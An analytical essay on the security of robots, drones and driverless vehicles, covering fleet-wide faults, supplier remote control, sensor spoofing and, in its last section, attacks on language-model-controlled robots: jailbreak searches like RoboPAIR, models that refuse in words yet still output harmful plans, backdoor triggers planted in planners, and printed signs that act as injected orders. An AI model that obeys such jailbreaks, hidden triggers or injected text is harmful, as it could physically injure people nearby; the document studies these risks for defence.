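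The figure of 81 needs the most caution. The group itself judged which flaws could affect physical safety, and it stresses that these are assessments, not proven attacks. The security company VicOne, which benefits if people worry about robot security, helped build the database. CTFtime, a listing site for hacking competitions, also names VicOne researchers as the organisers of the group's conference event. The count may still be right, but someone with no commercial interest in the result should repeat it.

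If dangerous flaws are as likely as others to have a confirmed fix, about 40 of the 81 do not have one. The database does not show how many robots are dangerous, because it records each flaw once, whether the flaw affects three laboratory prototypes or half a million vacuums.

### A fault that 10,000 vehicles share

Central control also changes how failures arrive. Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless vehicles, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in the road on any given day. If the vehicles fail independently, the average number of stops per day is

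10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

Now suppose that the vehicles never fail on their own but share software that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of stopping all of them. The average is still one stop per day, but the company will probably see none for years and then 10,000 at once.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stops | about 37% | 99.99% |
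| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 100 |
| Worst day in 27 years | probably 6 or 7 stops | 10,000 stops, if the fault appears |

The standard deviation measures how much a typical day differs from the average. It grows with the square root of the fleet's size when faults are independent, so a larger fleet is proportionately more predictable. When vehicles share a fault, it grows in direct proportion to the fleet's size, so adding vehicles does not make the fleet proportionately more predictable.

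The same average can describe very different effects on a city. One stopped car a day is a nuisance that a single recovery crew can handle. If 10,000 cars stopped at once and would not restart, a company with 20 crews, each clearing ten cars a day, would need 50 days to remove them. Ambulances and fire engines would have to get round the remaining cars in the meantime. Fleets have also stopped without an attack, and whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicles are.

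Experience on the road provides little evidence about this danger. A company would have about a 90 per cent chance of going three years without seeing the shared fault. Its vehicles would have accumulated nearly 11 million vehicle-days by then, but because they all test the shared software on the same days, the company would have only about 1,100 observations for this purpose. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, because the cars meet different traffic, but weak evidence about a failure of the whole fleet, because the cars depend on common software.

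An attacker who controlled the shared software could wait for the evening rush hour, and might do something worse than stop the cars.

Companies can limit the damage by sending an update to 100 vehicles first and waiting a week. That would catch most accidental faults, but an attacker can write code that does nothing until every vehicle has it. Companies can also divide the fleet into 20 groups of 500, each with its own keys, so that a stolen key opens only one group. This would have helped against the Shark flaw if the cloud service had enforced the boundaries. Dividing the fleet helps much less if every group runs the same faulty program, because the attacker can repeat the break-in 20 times.

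The company can also require two employees to approve any fleet-wide command, with the vehicles checking both signatures. That way, one stolen password or one angry employee isn't enough to command the fleet. The second approval delays urgent commands, such as telling cars to avoid a flooded road, so it makes sense to exempt a few harmless commands and be strict about steering, brakes and updates.

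Removing central control altogether would be a poor solution. SharkNinja could protect every affected vacuum in one day because it controlled the cloud service. If each owner had needed to install a fix, many vacuums would probably still be vulnerable.

### What suppliers can do without breaking in

A supplier who can update a machine can, in principle, make it do anything its actuators allow, because an update can replace the program that commands them. The supplier does not need to exploit a security flaw, because its servers pass every authentication check and the owner agreed to the updates when they bought the machine.

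daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* describes an engineer whose vacuum stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to its manufacturer. He found remote-access software on it and evidence that the manufacturer had sent a command to disable it. He eventually got it working again without the internet. This is one owner's account, and the manufacturer may have had another explanation, but it shows that owning a machine does not guarantee control over it.

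The same power can also stop thieves from using a machine. In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and somebody locked the machines remotely. Few people objected. But the same lock would also work against a farmer who owns the machine, so farmers have to trust the company not to misuse it and to keep intruders from doing so.

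In 2025, the Norwegian transport company Ruter tested how much control manufacturers have over two electric city buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It took the buses underground, where outside radio signals could not reach them. Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnosis, including to the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

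The test showed what Yutong was able to do, but found no sign that the company had misused this ability. The danger it identified was that buses could be stopped, since a driver still did the steering. Yutong said it used the data for maintenance and complied with local law. The two buses may also differ partly because of their age, since manufacturers of all nationalities have been adding remote updates to new vehicles.

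The security argument holds even if Yutong has no bad intentions. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so in a crisis the government might order a company to use its access. A criminal might also steal that access, or an employee might abuse it. A country that depends on one foreign supplier for most of its buses could lose them all at once, as with the shared fault in the previous example, except that here a government could choose when it happens.

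The United States has gone further with drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of security risks. New models on the list cannot get approval for sale. Owners could keep flying their existing drones, and shops could keep selling models already approved. The commission soon temporarily exempted some drones, including models the Pentagon had cleared.

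There are good objections to such a rule. DJI supplies well over half of the American market by most estimates, and police forces, farmers and surveyors bought its drones because they were cheap and worked well. American alternatives often cost several times as much. A fire service that can afford only one drone instead of three may find fewer missing people, so the rule could also make people less safe. DJI also complained that no agency had carried out the security audit of its products that Congress had called for.

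The rule is also crude. It sorts drones by where they come from, regardless of who can send them updates or whether they check those updates, so a Swiss drone starts out on the same list as a Chinese one. An American drone that accepts unsigned updates could be easier for a hostile government to take over than a well-designed Chinese one. Since old drones stay in use, the rule reduces the present risk only slowly.

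Its defenders can answer that a supplier can replace software after an inspector approves it, and that no test of a drone can establish what its manufacturer will do during a war. This is a strong argument for keeping a potential enemy's updates out of military bases and power stations, but a weaker one for keeping them out of drones that photograph roofs.

Owners who neither ban a supplier nor simply trust it can control the channel through which it reaches the machine. Ruter planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached the buses. An owner can also require the supplier to show that the machine works offline, and can insist that every update carry both the owner's and the supplier's signatures before it takes effect. These measures need staff, whom a transport company with hundreds of buses can employ but a household with one robot vacuum cannot.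 Delaying updates also leaves the machine longer with flaws that the next update would have fixed.

### Owners who mean harm

An owner who uses the machine to attack someone passes all the checks described so far, because they are authorized to log in and are doing what the manufacturer lets owners do. Better passwords would not stop them, and might even protect them from the police.

War offers the most examples. In Ukraine both sides have used small commercial drones as weapons, making them drop grenades or crash with explosives on board. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked deep inside Russia and struck bombers at several air bases. The lorries had carried the drones close enough to reach the bases despite their short range. A single drone of this size carries a modest charge, but when it hits a parked bomber full of fuel, the fuel supplies much of the energy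 that destroys the aircraft.

Ukrainian units use ground robots to take ammunition and food to forward positions and bring back wounded soldiers, which spares people some of the most dangerous journeys of the war. Other ground robots carry machine guns or mines. The underlying vehicle is often much the same and only the load differs, so it is hard to control such machines at the point of sale.

In October 2022 six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots and asked their customers not to either. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 had already appeared at a trade fair with a rifle, did not sign. In 2024 Chinese soldiers showed journalists a robot dog with a rifle on its back that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the military. That may be true even if the robot was Unitree's, because anyone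 can buy a robot dog through a third party and attach a weapon to it.

Police have also used a robot to kill. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five officers and then barricaded himself in a college building. The police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge and detonated it beside him. The robot followed its operators' commands. Whether the police should have used it this way is a question about the lawful use of force, which security engineers could not have settled in the robot's software.

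Civilian misuse of drones can cause serious disruption even if the drones don't hit anything. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for much of two days, affecting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The police never found a culprit or a drone, and some people still doubt that there was a drone. In September 2025, drone sightings shut Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours. Airports have little choice but to stop flights, because a small drone in an engine could endanger hundreds of people. Anyone who can make it seem that a drone is present can therefore stop the traffic.

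A single false message can also take a fleet of delivery robots out of service without anyone tampering with their software. In October 2023 a student at Oregon State University falsely claimed that there were bombs in the campus's Starship food robots. The university told people to stay away from the robots and not to open them, and staff moved them to a safe place for inspection.

### Number plates and invisible fences

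Two common measures against misuse are identification broadcasts and no-fly software. US rules require most drones to broadcast an identity number, their position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Members of the public nearby can read the broadcast on a phone, and the authorities can match the number to a registered owner. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt.

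The system works like a number plate. It helps police find a careless pilot who flies over a stadium, and it lets an airport recognise a surveyor who has permission to be there. It cannot stop a drone, and a pilot who plans a crime can switch the broadcast off or build a drone without one. The broadcasts also lack authentication, so anyone with a small transmitter can fake signals from drones that don't exist. If an airport closed its runway for every broadcast, pranksters could use fake signals to cause a shutdown like the one at Gatwick.

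A drone's failure to broadcast is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose that 1,000 lawful drones fly near a city in a week and that 5 per cent of them fail to broadcast, because they are exempt or their equipment is faulty. One hostile drone also flies without broadcasting. The police see 51 silent drones, of which 50 are harmless. A silent drone deserves more attention than one that broadcasts, but shooting it down on that evidence alone would nearly always be a mistake.

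Publishing a drone pilot's position helps a police officer find and talk to the pilot, but it equally helps an angry neighbour or a robber find them. In a war zone, it could get the pilot killed.

No-fly software, or *geofencing*, compares a drone's estimated position with a map and keeps the drone out of forbidden areas. After an off-duty government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in January 2015, DJI released an update that blocked flights over central Washington. One company could thus restrict thousands of pilots within days, an example of premise 6 that benefited the public.

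Ten years later DJI replaced most of its compulsory blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It argued that regulators hold pilots responsible for where they fly, and that the warnings would match the government's maps. Compulsory blocks had also delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency crews. Critics replied that the company was removing a barrier that barely inconvenienced careful pilots.

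Only days earlier, a drone had punched the hole in the firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Its pilot had flown it about 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. His lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed. If so, the case supports both sides, since a working block would have prevented the collision, but a pilot who expects the software to stop him may check less carefully.

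Geofencing is most useful against pilots who don't know the rules or aren't paying attention, who probably account for most flights in the wrong place. A determined owner can modify the software, buy a drone without it or feed the drone a false position. Outdated maps are another weakness, because geofencing can't enforce a temporary ban around a wildfire until the drone receives the update.

A version that owners could not override would stop more of them, but it would also let whoever controls the map ground every drone that uses it. An intruder who marked a whole country as forbidden could stop deliveries, searches and crop spraying with one update. If the drones responded by landing at once, some would come down on roads. A safer design would let a new map prevent take-off but still let drones already in the air fly home.

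## Deceiving the sensors

A drone's owner can defeat its geofence by giving it a false position, without changing its software. A stranger with a radio transmitter could mislead someone else's drone in the same way, and neither a password nor a signed update would stop the attack. Premise 3 is about such attacks through a machine's sensors.

*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *Jamming* drowns the real signal in noise, so the sensor gives no useful reading. An attacker can also deceive a machine without sending any signal, by changing an object in front of it.

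### Satellite positioning

Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late adds 30 metres to the measured distance. The signals come from about 20,000 km away and are extremely weak on arrival, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. The civilian signal format is public, and most receivers do not check who sent a signal.

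A sudden jump in position is easy to notice. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against vehicles, describes a gentler method, in which the false signal first matches the real one and then gradually overpowers it. In June 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small unmanned helicopter hovering over the New Mexico desert. The team sent a signal from a hilltop about 600 metres away that made the helicopter appear to be rising. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The team knew which aircraft it was targeting and where it was hovering, which a real attacker might not know.

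Interference with satellite signals has since become routine. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The two figures evidently measure different things, and neither reliably shows how fast the problem is growing.

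Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation also affect ships. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) describes both as widespread in certain parts of the world. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed false satellite positions.

The danger on land can come from a country's own forces. According to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026), a medical flight crashed at night into mountains in New Mexico after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. The incident shows that interference can reach a machine nobody was aiming at, though it does not establish that the jamming caused the crash, since pilots have other instruments. A delivery drone in the same area would also have lost its satellite position, and it would have had no pilot on board to navigate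 by sight.

### From a false position to a wrong movement

Suppose a delivery drone is flying north along a street at 10 metres per second, 8 metres from the buildings on its west side. A spoofer shifts the drone's apparent position east by half a metre every second.

The drone's estimator first uses the motion sensors to predict where the drone should be, then corrects the prediction with the satellite reading:

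x̂ = p + K (z − p)

Here p is the predicted position, z the satellite reading, and K a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the reading gets. The estimator also rejects any reading more than, say, 3 metres from the prediction. It would reject a sudden jump of 30 metres, but at five readings a second the false position moves only 10 centimetres between readings, so the estimator accepts it.

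The estimated position is now slightly east of the route, so the planning program sets a course slightly to the west. The mixer speeds up the motors on the east side, and the drone leans west. After two seconds it is about a metre off its route, and after 16 seconds it reaches the wall. As with the hovering drone, the ground station shows nothing wrong.

When the error is noticed late, the drone also travels further forward before it stops. At 10 metres per second, it flies another 20 metres during a two-second delay, before anyone or anything begins to respond. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 more metres to stop.

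Motion sensors can expose a sudden jump in the satellite position but not a slow drift. Radio signals in the satellite band cannot alter them, but their own errors build up, as the hovering drone's tilt error did. An accelerometer that is off by only 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position out by 6.4 metres after 16 seconds, nearly as much as the spoofer's 8 metres. Cardenas describes the same weakness in control systems generally, where false readings small enough to escape fault detection can, over a long time, drive a system into a dangerous condition.

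A self-driving car is harder to move off course with false satellite signals because it also compares lidar or camera data with a detailed map. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker waits until the other sensors' readings are uncertain and the satellite reading has the most weight. The attack shifted a car's estimated position far enough to take it off the road, but the attacker had to send the false signal continuously, which is the main obstacle according to the review.

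Even a small error in a car's estimate of its own position can affect more than its steering, because the car uses that estimate to calculate where other vehicles are. When Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's position in recorded driving data by less than a metre, its software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. A car acting on that prediction might brake or swerve for no reason.

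### Laser ranging

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the reflection. The distance to the object is

d = c t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between firing and return. A reflection that comes back after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar registers something at 15 metres. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2020 paper on such attacks, explains that the false pulse travels through the same physical channel as a real reflection, so the sensor trusts it. A strong enough laser can also overwrite real reflections, which removes an object instead of adding one.

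Most early tests took place indoors or at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack at road speed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On a private road, they placed a laser beside the lane, 10 metres from a pedestrian. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards them at up to 60 km/h, while an automatic aiming system tracked the lidar from as far as 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection program at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance excluding reaction time.

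Self-driving software did not control that car. In a separate test, the team drove a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, towards an inflatable dummy car at no more than 5 km/h. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short, but it hit the dummy when the laser was on. The team also made the vehicle detect a false wall while it was travelling at up to 15 km/h. It stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

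These tests make a serious crash plausible, though no test has yet combined high speed with self-driving software. Newer lidars are also harder to deceive. Some vary the timing of their pulses, and others send coded pairs, which manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. The researchers also defeated the coded pairs, and hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres with the car travelling at 60 km/h. The attack's effect at shorter distances is unclear, because the detection program often missed the pedestrian even with the laser off.

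*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use ordinary flat mirrors, rather than a laser, to redirect a lidar's pulses so that an object disappears or a false one appears. The resulting dangerous driving occurred in a simulator. A polished shopfront might have a similar effect by accident, and Feng and colleagues point out that an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure as an attacker's laser pulse. Protecting a machine against one will often protect it against the other.

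Mules and delivery robots can also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching the shapes around them to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a way to disrupt this with a roadside laser. It assumes that the attacker knows the robot's route and that the robot has no other sensors with which to check its position. An attacker might well know the route of a robot that makes the same delivery every day, but a robot that also counts the turns of its wheels could use that count to check its position.

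### Motion sensors and sound

A drone's gyroscope measures rotation with a tiny vibrating mass inside a chip. When the drone turns, the mass swings slightly to one side, and the chip converts this deflection into a rate of rotation. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency shakes it strongly, which can produce a reading of rotation when the drone is level. The controller then corrects for a tilt that does not exist.

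In 2015 Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope by playing sound at them from an ordinary loudspeaker 10 centimetres away (*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*). Seven gave badly wrong readings, some at frequencies people can hear and others above that range. The team then tried the attack on two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other stayed in the air.

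The speaker was attached to the drone, so the trials did not show that the attack works from a distance. The researchers estimated that a sound of 140 decibels could bring down a drone from about 40 metres away (*sound can knock drones out of the air*, Discover). An attacker would need powerful equipment to make a sound that loud, and it could damage the hearing of people nearby, including the attacker.

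Engineers can protect a gyroscope with foam or choose one that is sensitive to a different frequency. Both measures are cheap in a new design but awkward to add to a drone already sold. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) worked on recovering the gyroscope's true readings during an attack, which could help drones whose hardware the owner cannot change.

Sensor errors can destabilise a legged robot faster than a wheeled one. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, estimates that corrupted readings can destabilise a four-legged robot in under 50 milliseconds and a drone in 50 to 500, while wheeled robots can usually tolerate them for more than 500. These are broad categories, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of machine. A supervisor cannot press a stop button within 50 milliseconds, so a legged robot has to detect and correct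 such errors by itself.

### Cameras and altered signs

A camera records the brightness and colour of light, and a learned model then classifies the patterns in the picture. Carefully designed stickers on a stop sign can change the classification while a person still recognises the sign. The light reaching the camera is genuine, so checking where the signal came from would not help. (Printed words can also act as instructions to some newer robots.)

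*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving. It involved only one system, so it did not show how widely the attack would work.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands against three published methods for hiding signs with stickers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public recognition models. They then drove towards the signs at about 8 km/h in an empty rooftop car park. In the original papers, the methods had worked 51.6 per cent of the time on average against unfamiliar recognition models. Against the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.7 per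 cent. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same model of car.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars store a sign once they have detected it. In one experiment the researchers showed a sign for a second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still responded to the missing sign. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers have to work every time the camera could detect it. A fake sign has to work only once. If an attack has a probability p of success at each look, and there are n independent looks, the chances are

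hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten looks, this gives:

| Success at each look | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

The looks are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same sticker in the same light will tend to keep working or keep failing, so hiding a sign is probably easier than the table suggests. Stored signs also can't explain all of the results, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and both successes were against a car that did.

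The low average is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a printer can fool any car's sensors. It is less reassuring about a determined attacker, who could rent the right model and try stickers in private until one worked. Each combination had only three runs, so a sticker that failed might occasionally succeed in other light.

Even a successful attack might not change how these cars drove. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, who could still see the road. A driverless car lacks this human check, but it can compare what its cameras detect with a map that already contains the stop sign.

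### Outside the laboratory

For every kind of sensor, laboratory tests of attacks differ from conditions on the road. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined several sensors. The other 55 might still work on such a system, but published tests have not shown that they do.

Commercial software can also block an attack by accident. One published attack causes a car's software to predict, wrongly, that a parked vehicle is about to move. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, doesn't predict the movement of objects below a certain speed, so it would block this attack.

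An attacker would need to know which sensors the machine has, get close enough with a clear line of sight, and keep up the deception long enough to affect its movements. The false object must also appear in the right place, since a vehicle will not brake for a false car far from the road. Sato and colleagues needed expensive equipment and a straight, flat road for the lidar attack at 60 km/h. They see no major technical barrier to using it on public roads, but acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own defences.

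There are simpler ways to interfere with a driverless car. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was a real attack through the sensors and needed no knowledge of lidar, but it didn't cause a crash. Someone who wants to injure people can throw a rock from a bridge. Expensive sensor attacks would mainly suit someone who wanted a crash to look like the machine's own fault.

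Human drivers also depend on their surroundings, so Premise 3 is not unique to machines. In 1996 three teenagers died at a crossroads in Florida where the stop sign was down. But machines add two difficulties. First, people cannot see an infrared laser or hear a false satellite signal, so a passenger may have no warning. Second, a trick that works on one car will probably work on others with the same sensors and software, whereas human drivers vary.

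The evidence for premise 3 is strongest for satellite positioning, where interference already affects large areas and needs no careful aim. Researchers have shown that lidar, cameras and gyroscopes can be deceived, but there is little public evidence of criminals doing so. *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), found no major publicly documented cyberattack of any kind on a humanoid.

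### Checking the sensors, and what it costs

A machine can compare sensors that work in different ways. If its camera detects a pedestrian and its lidar does not, one of them is wrong, and designers must decide how the machine should respond. If a car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian, but can stop the car by making one sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there. Requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes prevents these false stops, but an attacker can then cause a collision by hiding a pedestrian from only one sensor.

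In a town, it is usually better to risk an unnecessary stop. The choice is harder on a motorway, because sudden braking can also cause a crash. Adding radar would allow a majority decision when the camera and lidar disagree, but would require more equipment, power and computing. Adding more lidars would help less, since each usually covers a different area. Combining sensors does not make deception impossible, as researchers have designed objects that mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time.

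Some defences change the signal. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered an authentication service that lets receivers check whether navigation data came from them. It helps only receivers that make the check, and it cannot prevent jamming or fully protect against someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay. Lidar makers could use more complex pulse codes, but Sato and colleagues note that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which might endanger people's eyes.

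Engineers can also check readings against physics. A car travelling at 10 metres per second cannot move 30 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, and a real obstacle should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. The difficulty is deciding how large a discrepancy to allow. If a check wrongly rejects one genuine reading in a million, at ten readings a second, one vehicle has a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, but a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has one every 100 seconds. A looser limit reduces false alarms but lets a slow drift in the readings grow larger before the check detects it. Waiting for several bad readings in a row also reduces false alarms, but the machine keeps moving while it waits.

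Slowing down makes that wait less dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only 5 from 30 km/h. The car can slow before it has worked out which sensor is wrong, and speed up again if the disagreement disappears. This makes journeys longer and lets attackers hold up traffic just by making the sensors disagree, but those drawbacks are usually worth accepting to avoid hitting someone. A drone benefits less from slowing down, because even when hovering it needs a reliable position to avoid being blown into a wall.

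## When a language model chooses the movements

A robot whose sensors all agree can still do something dangerous if the program that chooses its movements misinterprets their readings. In a growing number of robots, that program is a *large language model*, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and often pictures and produces text. People can give such a robot orders in ordinary language, and it can handle rooms and objects that no engineer prepared it for. But nobody has worked out in advance what it will do with a given order.

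### Plans and movements

Engineers connect these models to robots in two main ways. In one, the model is a planner. It reads the order, along with a camera picture or a list of nearby objects, and writes a plan from a fixed set of commands such as "go to", "pick up" and "place". Ordinary robot software then works out the path and the motor signals. The model can refuse in words. Because the plan exists as text before anything moves, a person or another program can also read it and stop it. But a refusal helps only if the robot's software acts on it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes models that refuse an order in words and still output the plan for carrying it out.

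In the other design, a *vision-language-action model* takes in pictures and words and outputs the movements themselves. Engineers make one by further training a vision-language model on demonstrations of robot tasks. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Jump In* that these models learn by imitation, so nothing in their training teaches them to decline an order they can carry out. They also can't refuse in words, and the closest they can come is to keep still. Any real check has to come from outside the model, either from a program that screens the order first or from a filter on the motor commands.

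### One order in two rooms

Few robot movements are wrong in every situation, unlike explaining how to build a bomb, which a chatbot should not do for anyone. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Suppose that a woman with flu is lying on her sofa and tells a household robot to put her tablets on the coffee table. A planner might write:

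1. go to the kitchen
2. pick up the tablets
3. go to the living room
4. place the tablets on the coffee table

If she lives alone, this is what she needs. If a two-year-old is on the carpet beside the table, the same action is dangerous, even though the instruction, plan, speed and grip have not changed. A limit on force or distance would not stop the robot, because it never comes near the child. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* separates action safety, which means keeping within physical limits, from decision safety, which means doing the right thing in the context. With the child there, the robot meets the requirements of action safety but not those of decision safety.

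A program that screens only the words cannot solve this. It has to give the same verdict in both rooms, so if a child is present on a fraction q of occasions, it will be wrong at least this often:

min(q, 1 − q)

If a child is present one time in five, a screen that always allows the order will let through every dangerous case. Always blocking the order will be wrong the other four times in five, and the woman will soon switch the screen off.

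Looking at the room helps, but the robot would also need to remember that a child lives there, since the child may be in the hall and walk in ten minutes later. A flat rule against bringing medicine near children would stop the robot from bringing a father the syrup for his feverish son. In the second room, the robot should probably hand the tablets to the woman or ask where else to put them.

If the child does swallow the tablets, there are three possible explanations, which are easy to run together:

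- **A malicious instruction.** Somebody wanted the child to reach the tablets and gave an order that sounded innocent.
- **A misread scene.** The robot took the bottle for a pepper mill, or failed to detect the child behind a cushion.
- **A task wrongly pursued.** Nobody was attacking and the robot identified both the tablets and the child, but it put the bottle there anyway because that was the order.

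All three cases end in the same injury, but they need different remedies. Restricting who can give orders helps against malice, including an intruder with a stolen login, and better perception helps when the robot misreads its surroundings. Neither prevents the injury when a robot that sees the room clearly follows a lawful order from its owner.

### Orders meant to do harm

AI companies train their language models to decline harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording a request that gets round this training. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a system that automates the search for jailbreaks that work on robots. One language model proposes wordings while others score the replies and check that the robot could execute them. The team tested RoboPAIR on a driving model from Nvidia, a small wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner,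 and Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog that they could reach only by voice. The driving model wrote plans for recorded video clips and did not control a car. RoboPAIR often had a 100% success rate, and it usually found a jailbreak within a few attempts.

Those models are old now, but *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboPAIR and three other attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a newer Google model for robots. The model received an instruction with a still picture and had to accept or decline. Without an attack, it declined 88 per cent of harmful instructions and accepted 98 per cent of harmless ones. RoboPAIR got it to accept an average of 57 per cent of the harmful ones, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent across six sets of pictures. The strongest of the other attacks averaged 76 per cent.

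So the newer model resisted more often than the robots of 2024, but not reliably. The wide range also suggests that a single success rate for an attack means little unless readers know which scenes were used. The team attacked only this model, which had been the least strict of five without an attack. Other models might have resisted better.

Vision-language-action models can carry out harmful instructions without a jailbreak. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) added harmful reasons to five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting food in a bowl to make a dog ill. A model called π0.5 completed the task in 95 to 97 per cent of runs, whether the stated reason was harmful or harmless.

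They also tested three programs that screen text for harmful requests. These flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the orders in which the harm was explicit, but at most 6 per cent of those in which it was only implied. Human readers recognised the implied harm in 82 per cent of cases. At settings strict enough to stop half of the implied-harm runs, most of the programs also flagged about one harmless order in ten, or about five false alarms a day in a household that gives 50 harmless orders.

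Another idea is to monitor the model's internal signals instead of the words. In the language models that engineers use to build these robot models, a simple statistical test on the signals separated harmful from harmless orders almost perfectly. The test worked much less well after robot training, particularly for implied harm, and a monitor built on π0.5 flagged only 12 to 16 per cent of harmful orders. Models seem to lose some of what they had learned about harm when they are trained to move, though the information may remain in a form the test cannot detect.

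### Triggers hidden in a planner

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model before anyone buys the robot. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in robot planners that ran on a general language model. They changed only a small set of extra parameters that adapt the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work. In their scenario, the attacker either supplies the data used to train these parameters or does the training.

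The planner then wrote normal plans for normal orders. When an order contained a trigger, it wrote a harmful plan that the robot could carry out, and at least one trigger worked every time. The team planted up to 20 triggers at once because existing backdoor detection methods mostly look for a single strong one. In a physical test, a mobile robot that should have cut a plastic apple made the cutting motion on a model hand instead. Patel (2026) stresses in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the researchers had compromised the model beforehand, so an ordinary robot would not react to the trigger.

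Routine testing is nearly useless against this attack because the model produces ordinary plans unless an order contains the trigger. The attack extends the problem of trusting suppliers, since whoever adapted the model needs no access to the robot after the sale. But somebody still has to get the trigger into an order, so restricting who can give orders helps.

### Printed words that a robot takes for orders

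A robot that uses a language model may treat words in its camera picture as an order, because the model takes in the picture and the user's order together. The robot can therefore go wrong even when it reads a sign correctly, which is a separate problem from stickers that make a camera system misread a stop sign.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed printed signs in view of several such systems. In simulation, the signs changed the decisions of a system that tracks objects from the air in up to 95.5 per cent of trials, a driving system in up to 81.8 per cent, and a drone choosing an emergency landing site in up to 72.8 per cent. With a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached 87 per cent. The signs worked in English, Chinese and Spanish.

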